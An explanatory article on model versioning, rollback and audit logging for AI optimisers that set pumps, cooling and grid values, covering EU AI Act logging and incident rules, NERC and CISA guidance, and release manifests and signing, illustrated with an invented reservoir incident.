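# Model versioning, rollback and audit logging for AI-assisted decisions in critical infrastructure

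## How an optimiser changes decisions in a running facility

Model versioning, rollback and audit logging help control changes to software. Versioning identifies each state of a program, so that an engineer can later establish exactly what was running. Rollback replaces a new version with an earlier one. An audit log is a lasting record of what the software and the people around it did, with enough detail for someone who was not there to check it. These practices are routine in ordinary software, but they matter more in critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, water works, data centres and process plants on which other services depend. There, a software change can move water, heat or current before anyone notices, and rollback does not reverse those physical effects.

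An optimiser is a program that chooses operating values to meet a goal, such as low energy use, within stated limits. Here the term means an optimiser with at least one part that learned from data, typically a model that predicts how the plant will respond. Its output is usually a setpoint, the target value that a controller then tries to hold, such as a flow of 500 m³/h. This output depends on the model, the preparation of the data, the limits, the settings and the surrounding software. A release is everything that engineers put into service together.

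### From sensor to pump

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, explains these systems starting with the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with its setpoint and, following a fixed algorithm, commands an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats. On site, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Remote stations may use a similar device called a remote terminal unit.

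Supervisory control sits above these local loops. Water networks, pipelines and power grids spread over long distances, and their operators mostly use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which a control centre polls the field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. The centre displays the readings on the operators' screens, raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the field when needed. A refinery or treatment works on a single site more often has a distributed control system, which divides the work between supervisor and local controllers in much the same way. In both, a plant database called the historian stores sensor readings over time, often in compressed form.

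Many hazardous plants add a safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold that engineers fixed in advance. It takes no part in everyday control and has its own sensors, logic and final devices. According to NIST, designers often keep it independent of the control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer products let the two communicate. NIST says these systems are typically used in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, so a given reservoir may not have one.

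At a pumping station that fills a reservoir, for example, a level sensor reads 3.5 m. The remote terminal unit holds the reading until the control centre polls it, and the control server then displays it and passes it to the historian. Without an optimiser, an operator or a fixed rule picks a flow based on the level and the time of day. An optimiser instead collects the level and many other readings, predicts demand, calculates which flow would best serve the goal and returns that value to the control server. The server may check the value against permitted limits before sending it to the pump controller as a setpoint. The controller then repeatedly adjusts the pumps' speed to match the measured flow to the setpoint, until the next setpoint arrives.

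Control loops are often nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint for an inner one. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. An optimiser that runs every few minutes adds another loop at the slow end of that range. It takes over choosing the setpoint and leaves the rest of the control chain unchanged.

A fault in an optimiser's output can be hard to investigate because the equipment carries out a wrong setpoint correctly. If the optimiser sets the flow to 100 m³/h when the town needs 500, the pump controller will hold it at 100 m³/h. The valve, motor and flow meter all work, so no device reports a failure. The safety system may not react either, because it responds to thresholds and a reservoir can drain for hours before it reaches one. The historian will show a steady flow that matches the setpoint. It may not show which optimiser release produced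 that setpoint or which readings went into it, because it is designed to store plant measurements.

### Advice and direct control

Some optimisers only display a proposed setpoint, and a member of staff decides whether to enter it. Others write the setpoint to the control system themselves. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (2025), Smolaks, an analyst at the data centre certification and survey company Uptime Institute, calls it essential to separate recommendations from actions. He adds that some products can do both, so the product name alone doesn't show which arrangement a site uses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies draw a similar distinction between passive and active systems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They worry that a problem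 in an active system can escalate before operators notice it.

The difference that matters for accountability is when people make decisions. With an advisory system, someone accepts, alters or ignores each proposal before it can affect the plant. With direct control, people decide earlier and less often. They set the limits, approve the release and switch the system on, and after that they mainly decide whether to leave it on. An investigator who looks only for an operator's approval of a harmful setpoint under direct control will find none, and may wrongly conclude that no person decided anything.

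The boundary between proposing and deciding can also blur in use. CISA and its partners warn that staff may rely too heavily on AI and lose the skill of running equipment without it. An operator who has accepted every proposal for a year still formally makes the decisions, but may have become a very weak check on the optimiser.

Google's data-centre cooling is still an unusually well-described example of a move from AI recommendations to direct AI control, though an old one. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended actions for staff to carry out. Operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saves energy, but they also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.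 By August 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

Every five minutes, the 2018 system's cloud software took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors and fed it to neural networks, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software estimated its confidence in each action and dropped those with low confidence. From the rest, it selected the actions that would use the least energy while satisfying the data-centre operators' list of safety constraints. It then sent these instructions to the site, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

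That double check is one of eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. Others monitored continuously for constraint violations, moved the plant to a neutral state if one occurred, and smoothed the handover so that the change of control did not jolt the plant. Operators could override any action and could leave AI control at any time, which returned the site to its conventional rules. Such a return to conventional automation or to staff, with no learned model involved, is a fallback, whereas a rollback keeps a learned model in control but reverts to an earlier release.

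Gamble and Gao report that the saving in cooling energy, relative to the historical baseline, grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months. These are the developers' own figures. They attribute the growth to additional training data, which rose over the same period from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. If learning from new data drove the improvement, the model in control in the summer of 2018 was not the one that Google had launched. They also expected to widen the system's operating boundaries as the technology matured, so an investigator would need to know which model and which operating boundaries were in force on the day in question. Gamble and Gao do not describe how Google identified or withdrew successive versions.

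In their account, one operator expressed amazement that the system had learned to take advantage of winter conditions by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The surprising setpoint was a good one, so staff and investigators cannot treat an odd value as proof of a fault. Staff who have seen several odd values turn out well may also be slower to question the next.

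Constraints in the cloud and on site can stop a value that is dangerous in itself. They will still let through a value that is well within the permitted range but wrong for that hour, unless someone has written a constraint that takes the hour into account.

### What operators were running in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public record for these two years concerns what suppliers sell or what operators would accept. There is less evidence of what actually controls equipment.

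In power grids, the documented uses are mostly forecasts and advice. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) sorts its projects by maturity. Two tools forecast in real time the charge in the grid's batteries and the power that large flexible consumers will draw. They update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. A tool for spotting anomalies in market prices was still in development in August 2025. The paper lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use, to speed up a slow calculation so that engineers can study more cases.

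Older international evidence is similar. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, so it is weak evidence about adoption now. CIGRE's working group chose five applications to study more closely: forecasting renewable output, assessing grid security, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and managing congestion on lines. The paper presents the technology largely as support for people in control rooms.

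Accountability still covers forecasts. If a control-room engineer commits too little reserve because a forecast was low, investigators will want the forecasting model's version and inputs, just as they would for an optimiser. The engineer's decision, an extra step between forecast and action, also needs a record.

The evidence for direct control is strongest in data centres. Smolaks names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as suppliers of products that automatically set equipment parameters such as cooling setpoints. Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage, which it credits to safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI controls develop a problem. This is the supplier's own claim, but the safeguard makes sense for a data centre, because too much cooling wastes energy while too little can stop the servers. A reservoir has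 no such simple fallback, because it can overflow as well as run low.

The supply of AI features is growing. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (June 2026), a survey of equipment and service suppliers, found that 37% offer AI features and another 25% are developing them. Cooling optimisation and energy management are the leading areas, at 40% each. However, an "AI feature" may be only a dashboard that offers advice, and these figures don't measure how many facilities use the features.

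Operators are more reserved. In the 2025 survey that Smolaks reports, Uptime Institute asked 630 of them which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. Of these, 73% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, 35% would let it control equipment, and only 14% would let it change configurations. Smolaks knew of no existing product that changes configurations. The 35% measures willingness, not how many sites already let AI control equipment.

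A year later, Uptime Institute (2026) found in its annual survey of operators that large cooling suppliers were building machine learning into their management tools, but operators' expectations of AI had declined. The share who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell by 11 percentage points, to 40%. In its announcement of the results, Uptime Institute (2026) said operators had the most trust in sensor analytics and predictive maintenance "rather than autonomous control".

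The same survey gives a reason for the shortage of published cases. Few organisations have experience with AI built specifically for data centres, and those that do are reluctant to publish for fear of giving away a competitive advantage. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how many optimisers are running, and operators have few published failures to learn from.

Water is the hardest sector to judge. CISA and its partners address OT in general, and their worked example concerns maintenance of an industrial generator. They list established and potential uses of AI at each layer, including small pre-trained models on some modern local controllers for tasks such as load balancing. They describe no water company that lets a learned model set its pump flows. Direct control of pumps is plausible because it uses the same technical parts as data-centre cooling: sensors, a predictive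 model, limits and a setpoint. However, this similarity does not show how common such control is.

### Four questions and an invented reservoir

After an incident in a facility with an optimiser, accountability comes down to four questions:

1. Which release was running?
2. What did it read?
3. What did it decide, and what did the staff decide?
4. Would a different decision have changed the outcome?

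Investigators can use good records made at the time to answer the questions about the release, its inputs and the decisions. The records alone cannot show whether a different decision would have changed the outcome, because that decision never happened. Investigators have to calculate what the plant would have done, and they need the records to do so. People often confuse these questions. A faulty release may have been in control without causing the harm, and the software may still be at fault even if a machine broke down.

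In an invented example, a town's water company runs a pump optimiser under direct control. Every 5 minutes the optimiser reads 2,000 values and sets the flow into a reservoir with a surface of 2,000 m². The level must stay between 2.0 and 5.0 m. The town draws 400 m³/h from 00:00 to 06:00 and 1,300 m³/h from 06:00 to 10:00. The pumps deliver at most 900 m³/h, so from 06:00 they run at full capacity and water already in the reservoir makes up the difference. The morning supply therefore depends on how far the optimiser fills the reservoir overnight.

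At midnight the level is 3.5 m, and release 15 replaces release 14. Both releases use the same model weights (the numbers learned in training), but the input table, which lists the meters the software reads, has changed. The new table omits three of the four district meters, which measure how much water each part of the town is drawing. With this table, release 15 pumps 100 m³/h during the night, whereas release 14 would pump 500 m³/h. Staff restore release 14 at 04:00. At 07:00 a pump trips (shuts itself off), and the remaining pumps can deliver only 600 m³/h. At 10:00 the level is 1.75 m, 0.25 m below the permitted minimum.

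| Time | Release in charge | Demand (m³/h) | Pumped (m³/h) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 15 | 400 | 100 | Release 15 replaces release 14 at midnight; level 3.5 m |
| 04:00–06:00 | 14 | 400 | 500 | Staff restore release 14 |
| 06:00–07:00 | 14 | 1,300 | 900 | Pumps at full capacity |
| 07:00–10:00 | 14 | 1,300 | 600 | One pump trips at 07:00; level 1.75 m at 10:00 |

Staff at the invented company now explain the morning in several ways, each starting from something true. At 10:00 the duty operator sees on the screen that a pump has tripped and that release 14 is running, as it has been for six hours. The operator concludes that the failure is mechanical and the update no longer matters. The maintenance crew replies that a fuller reservoir might have made up for the lost pump, and asks why so little water went in after midnight. The data team reports, correctly, that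 nobody changed the model. Someone else asks who approved the new input table and why nobody withdrew it for four hours.

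## Which records the rules require, and from whom

Some of the records that could settle the argument at the invented water company will exist only if the company or its supplier chose to keep them. The law may have required others, depending on where the plant is, what the supplier sold the optimiser to do, who counts as the supplier, and when the software went into service. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act of 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, power-grid companies must follow binding rules on security logs, but the federal guidance on AI in industrial plants is voluntary.

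The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The articles on keeping logs and reporting incidents date from 2024, so a company should check their current wording before relying on them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions in green and the deletions in red.

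### Is an energy-saving optimiser high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that runs a town's water pumps is therefore high-risk under point 2 only if it is a safety component, which is the hard part to decide.

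Under the 2024 definition, a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the articles, was narrower. It described the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples were water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A program that chooses pump flows to save electricity doesn't look much like either example.

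Recital 7 of the 2026 amendment narrows the first route. Under it, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not count. The European Union says it made the change because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

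On this reading, the hypothetical pump optimiser is probably outside the high-risk class if the company bought it only to cut its electricity bill. The optimiser helped bring the reservoir below its permitted minimum, but classification depends on what the provider intended the system to do.

This is less certain for two reasons. First, the exclusion covers only systems that serve *solely* such purposes, and a supplier may have promised more. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 12*, covers sales materials as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If the supplier also promises in a brochure that the optimiser will protect the town's reserve of water for firefighting, it has arguably given the optimiser a safety function. Second, recital 7 explains only what a safety function is and does not mention the other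 route, through dangerous failure. A company whose optimiser could hurt people if it failed should therefore read the amended definition in Article 3(14), because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot replace it.

The narrower definition reasonably avoids burdening many harmless tools, since almost any software in a water works could contribute to harm in some chain of events. But a test based on purpose fits optimisers badly. The damage an optimiser can do depends on which equipment it controls and how far it can move the setpoints, regardless of how it is marketed. An operator deciding what to record for its own protection would do better to start from what the optimiser can physically change than from its legal class.

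### When the duties begin

Article 12 applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute. It applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, dates three of the new provisions on safety components to 2 August 2028 as well, eight months after the infrastructure duties begin. One of the three is a new Article 6(1a), and Article 6(1) concerns regulated products, so the later date may not matter for a water company under Annex III. A company that relies on the narrower definition should find out before December 2027 whether the later date applies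 to it.

Under the 2024 text, the duties apply to a high-risk system already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the 2026 amendment kept this grace period for older systems and clarified its scope. This gives operators a legal reason to keep a dated history of releases. A company that claims the exemption in 2029 will have to show that its optimiser still has essentially the design it had in 2027, and it can't do so from the current version alone.

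### What a high-risk system has to log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text on its help site for the Act, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". They must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the operator's monitoring of it in use.

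Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for a pump optimiser, so one supplier might store all 2,000 input values for every decision while another stores only alarms and restarts, and both might claim to comply. A regulator could object that the second log records too little, since the article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not mention input values, setpoints or release numbers.

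The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In the invented case, release 15 dropped three district meters from the input table. Whether that was a substantial modification would depend on what the supplier had assessed beforehand. A log entry that reads "model unchanged, software updated" would be accurate but would omit the important change, the removal of the meters.

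### Who keeps the records

The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. When a water company buys an optimiser, the company is normally the deployer and its supplier is the provider. A company that builds an optimiser for its own pumps is both.

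A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the 2024 text, this happens when it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. So it also matters legally who approved the new input table at the invented company. If the optimiser were high-risk and the company's data team had substantially modified it, the provider's duties could pass to the company.

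Articles 19 and 26 of the 2024 text require both providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. That documentation must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions.

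Under this combination of rules, three years after an incident, the supplier may still have a full description of releases 14 and 15, but both parties may have lawfully deleted the logs that show which release was controlling the pumps during it.

The words "under its control" leave another gap, because the supplier and the water company may each hold only part of the record of a decision. If the optimiser runs on the supplier's cloud servers, the supplier has the inputs and the calculation, while the water company has the setpoint it received and the response of the pumps. Each can meet its own duty even though neither can reconstruct the decision alone. The Act does not by itself ensure that anyone will combine their records.

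### Reporting a serious incident

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Under Article 73 of the 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add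 to it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, the provider must report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

The incident at the invented reservoir would probably not meet the two-day test. A level of 1.75 m is serious for the company, but staff can refill a reservoir, so the disruption is hard to call irreversible. If the low level had drawn contaminated water into the pipes and made people seriously ill, the harm to health would count and the 15-day limit would apply. Article 73 applies only if the optimiser is high-risk.

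Article 73 also bars the provider, while investigating, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The wording concerns alterations made as part of an investigation, so it does not plainly stop an operator from restoring an earlier release to keep a town supplied. It still gives the provider and the operator a reason to preserve the faulty release and its logs before changing anything.

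### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 leaves the contents of the log so open that providers will look to technical standards for detail. Two are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the AI Act. Once a European standard of this kind is officially recognised, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

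Neither the international standard nor the European one was final on 5 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), had become a final draft. Its cover page shows that national bodies voted on the earlier draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. The European text was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies examine and comment on it.

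The German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The draft has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Log entries should link to the system's design decisions and data flows so that an auditor can follow its behaviour. They should also contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete logs. It prescribes no fixed format, so suppliers may adapt the sample data structure in an annex.

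For an optimiser, the trigger for human intervention adds to Article 12, which does not spell it out for infrastructure. It would cover the staff's decision to restore release 14 at 04:00. The rest of the list is mostly about errors: error codes and severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. Release 15 produced none of these, because nothing in the software failed. A supplier could log every error and still have few records of the four hours that matter most. The component identifiers could fill this gap if the supplier chose to include the release number and the input table among them.

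### Voluntary guidance in the United States and elsewhere

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies recommend that plant operators inventory their AI components and any other components that depend on them, and log the inputs and outputs of both. In the guidance's worked example, an audit trail holds all of the AI system's operating data, including timestamps.

They also want the logs to identify the AI separately from the usual machine and user names. Suppose that the invented company's optimiser and its night staff share one account on the control server. If the log shows that this account set the flow to 100 m³/h, an investigator can't tell whether the software or a person did it. Giving the optimiser its own account would let the investigator tell them apart, at almost no cost.

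CISA and its partners advise operators to maintain a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from a backup. Operators should also set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems. At the invented reservoir, the useful threshold would have been based on the water level, which fell by 0.15 m an hour under release 15 when it should have been rising. A rule that returned control after two hours of falling level would have triggered at 02:00, with the level at 3.2 m, two hours before staff intervened. The log would then need to record that the rule was triggered and who had set it.

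The guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements, according to its disclaimer. It sets no retention period, and its example of an audit trail does not list the release that produced each output. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one. They also say that current international AI standards broadly suit office and business computing rather than OT.

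NIST is working on guidance closer to the needs of infrastructure operators, but it is at an early stage. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* a profile that will adapt the institute's AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. Their examples of trustworthy systems include diagnostic assistants that give traceable, auditable reasons for their recommendations, and optimisers that degrade gracefully in adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors. These are aims for the profile, and the note does not specify what a log should contain or how long to keep it.

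The profile does not seem to have moved beyond that note. NIST's programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, mentions no draft. The parent framework is voluntary and under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

A separate NIST project may matter more for logs. The trade publication MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change to support investigations of AI incidents. This work could add material to its general guide to log management on events in a model's life cycle, the origin of models and data, and forensic evidence. The road map has no deadlines.

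### Security logs on the North American grid

Grid companies in North America already have binding rules on logs, written to address intrusions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards for the bulk power system (large power stations and high-voltage transmission). Its standard CIP-007-6 requires companies to log successful logins, failed attempts at access or login, and malicious code on their more important control systems, as far as the equipment allows. At the most critical systems and at many control centres, they must keep these logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible. They must also keep evidence of compliance for three years.

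CIP-007-6 was in force in 2025, but that September the US federal energy regulator proposed to approve a successor, CIP-007-7, which accommodates virtual machines. A grid company therefore needs to confirm which version applies to it now.

These logs can show whether an outsider broke in, but they contain very little about a poor decision by a legitimate optimiser. An optimiser that runs every five minutes can make 288 decisions a day after logging in once, and the security log may contain only that successful login, with no inputs, proposed values or release number. Another NERC standard, CIP-010, requires companies to record the software installed on these systems and to control changes to it. These records can help to date an update, but the standard does not specifically mention model weights or input tables, and a change to either may not look like new software.

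### Is six months enough?

The minimum periods differ widely, and the longest ones protect documents rather than decisions.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | Six months | Binding for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | Binding for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
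| Security-event logs (CIP-007-6) | Grid company | 90 days | Binding; check current version |
| Evidence of compliance with NERC's standards | Grid company | Three years | Binding |
| AI system logs (draft ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE summarises it) | Depends on the system | No fixed period; long-term storage only where law or regulation requires it | Draft |
| AI inputs and outputs (guidance from CISA and its partners) | Plant operator | None given | Voluntary |

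Keeping logs for six months is enough for an event like the one at the invented reservoir, where the harm followed within ten hours, but not for faults that depend on the season. Suppose a water company installs a new release in October that forecasts demand poorly only in hot weather. The first bad results appear in July, when the company may already have deleted the logs from October to December. Those logs would show how the release behaved when it was new and whether anyone had noticed a problem. A learned model can also lose accuracy gradually as pumps wear or a town grows, and staff can recognise a slow decline only by comparing recent logs with those from before it began.

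The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For an optimiser whose inputs vary with the weather, a regulator could reasonably argue that the appropriate period is longer. One full year of logs, plus the time it takes to notice and investigate a fault, seems a sensible minimum. Two years would allow staff to compare the same season under different releases.

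Storage is a weak objection to keeping these records for a system of this size. The invented optimiser reads 2,000 values 288 times a day, or about 210 million values a year, which at 8 bytes each take up roughly 1.7 gigabytes before compression, timestamps and labels. Confidentiality is a stronger objection. CISA and its partners warn that process measurements can reveal an organisation's activities, and participants in the NIST workshop that MeriTalk describes saw a tension between preserving evidence and protecting the sensitive information in it. Logs with user names also record how individual employees did their jobs. These are good reasons to restrict access and to delete data that no investigation would need, but they don't justify deleting, after six months, the record of which release produced each decision.

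### What an operator needs from its supplier

An operator that buys its optimiser can't produce most of these records alone. Under the Act, it would get some of them if the system is high-risk, but it may not yet know whether the system qualifies, and the definition may well exclude it. The operator can require the records by contract whether or not the system is high-risk.

CISA and its partners list what operators should demand from suppliers. The contract should give explicit details of the product's AI features. The supplier should provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components, and explain where its models come from and where they run. Besides the usual notices about security weaknesses, it should tell customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control the conditions under which staff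 can switch AI features on or off. The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can work on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. They want contracts for cloud services to cover incident response and the ability to audit.

These terms would have helped the invented company only in part. A bill of materials lists software components and may not include a table of meters. A duty to report known faults does not help when the supplier has not yet noticed the fault. To answer the questions that its staff were asking at 10:00, the company would also need the supplier to agree to:

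- notice before any part of a release changes, including input tables, limits and settings, with a description of the change;
- a release identifier attached to every setpoint that the optimiser sends;
- the inputs and outputs behind each decision, in a format that the company can read without the supplier's software;
- a retention period that matches the company's own, and a halt to deletion when either side reports an incident;
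- continued access to earlier releases, so that an investigator can examine them and the company can return to one;
- a named contact and a response time short enough to meet a two-day reporting deadline.

Suppliers may resist some of this because detailed inputs and outputs can reveal how a product works, and keeping old releases available costs money. As a compromise, the supplier could hold the sensitive parts and give an investigator or regulator access after an incident. This is weaker for the operator, which would then depend on the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product. The operator should at least keep its own copy of the setpoints it received, with their times and release identifiers, because those pass through its control system anyway.

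The duty to provide records also has to outlast the contract. If the invented company changed supplier, it could lose access to the old supplier's cloud within weeks, but the town or an insurer might still ask questions a year later.

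## Identifying the version that was running

Releases 14 and 15 of the invented optimiser choose very different pump flows but share the same weights, so a log with only the model's version number would show the same number before and after midnight.

A version number also changes only when someone remembers to change it, and a supplier may do so for a new model but not for a new table of settings. To establish what was running, the company needs to identify every part that can change the output.

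### The parts of a release

| Part | A change that could alter the pump flow |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Retraining after a wet summer lowers the predicted demand |
| Input table and units | A meter switches from m³/h to litres per second, so a flow of 500 arrives as 139 |
| Scaling constants, which convert raw readings to the range the model learned | A new average for one meter shifts every reading from it |
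| Forecasts | The supplier switches to another weather service |
| Objective weights, which set how much each goal counts | Electricity cost counts for more, so the optimiser keeps less water in reserve |
| Operating limits | Staff lower the maximum flow from 900 to 700 m³/h |
| Solver (the program that searches for the best flow) and its time limit | The search stops after 10 seconds instead of 60 and returns a worse answer |
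| Runtime library, which carries out the model's arithmetic | A new version rounds numbers differently |
| Hardware | A slower processor completes less of the search in the same time |
| Fallback thresholds | Conventional control takes over at a different water level |

Most of these are small files or single numbers that staff can edit in seconds, often without thinking of the edit as a software change. Some matter only in combination. For example, a slower processor changes the answer only if the solver runs out of time.

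The choice of forecasting service or model is part of the release, but the numbers it supplied on a given night are inputs, so they belong in the decision record with the meter readings.

### Fingerprints and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, here called its fingerprint. SHA-256, the most common choice in this field, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing one digit in an input table changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so if two fingerprints match, an engineer can treat the files as identical without opening either.

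A manifest lists the parts of a release with the fingerprint of each. The manifest is itself a file, so it has a fingerprint too:

F = H(name₁, H(part₁), name₂, H(part₂), …)

Here H is the hash function and F identifies the whole release. A change to any part changes its line in the manifest and therefore changes F.

Short manifests for the two invented releases might look like this, with each fingerprint cut to its first eight characters:

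| Part | Release 14 | Release 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c1e04ab | 7c1e04ab |
| **Input table and units** | **3f9a62d0** | **b84417ce** |
| Scaling constants | 15d7e9c2 | 15d7e9c2 |
| Forecast settings | a06b3318 | a06b3318 |
| Objective weights | 92fe51d4 | 92fe51d4 |
| Operating limits | 4d20b7f6 | 4d20b7f6 |
| Solver and time limit | e83c0a95 | e83c0a95 |
| Runtime library | 60a9f27b | 60a9f27b |
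| Hardware description | c75d1e38 | c75d1e38 |
| Fallback thresholds | 08b6c4e1 | 08b6c4e1 |
| Whole manifest (F) | 2ad1905f | d93e7b64 |

Comparing these two lists would take a minute and settle the argument about whether anything changed. The weights are the same, but the input tables differ. An engineer would then open both tables and find that three district meters are missing from the new one.

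The engineer needs the tables themselves for that last step, because a fingerprint shows that two files differ but not how. Saving a table with a different kind of line break also changes its fingerprint, although the optimiser would read the same values. The company therefore has to keep every file that a manifest lists. The same applies to settings that staff type into a screen, so the software should write them to a file and compute a new fingerprint whenever someone changes one.

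### Who approved the release

A digital signature connects a manifest to a person or organisation. The signer uses a private key, which only they hold, to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. One signature covers every part because the manifest lists each part's fingerprint.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main open standard for signing models. The standard uses a separate signature file that contains a list of all the files in a bundle, their hashes and a signature over the whole list. A company can sign with keys it already has or use a service called Sigstore, which spares signers from looking after long-lived keys. The bundle can include configuration files as well as weights, so the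 format allows a water company to sign its input table and limits.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature that may still change in incompatible ways. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from July, Maruseac said that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, creates signatures when users upload models and checks them on its own servers. He hoped that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used machine-learning frameworks, might one day check a model's signature before loading it and stop if the check failed. Operators that want this check today probably have to add it themselves.

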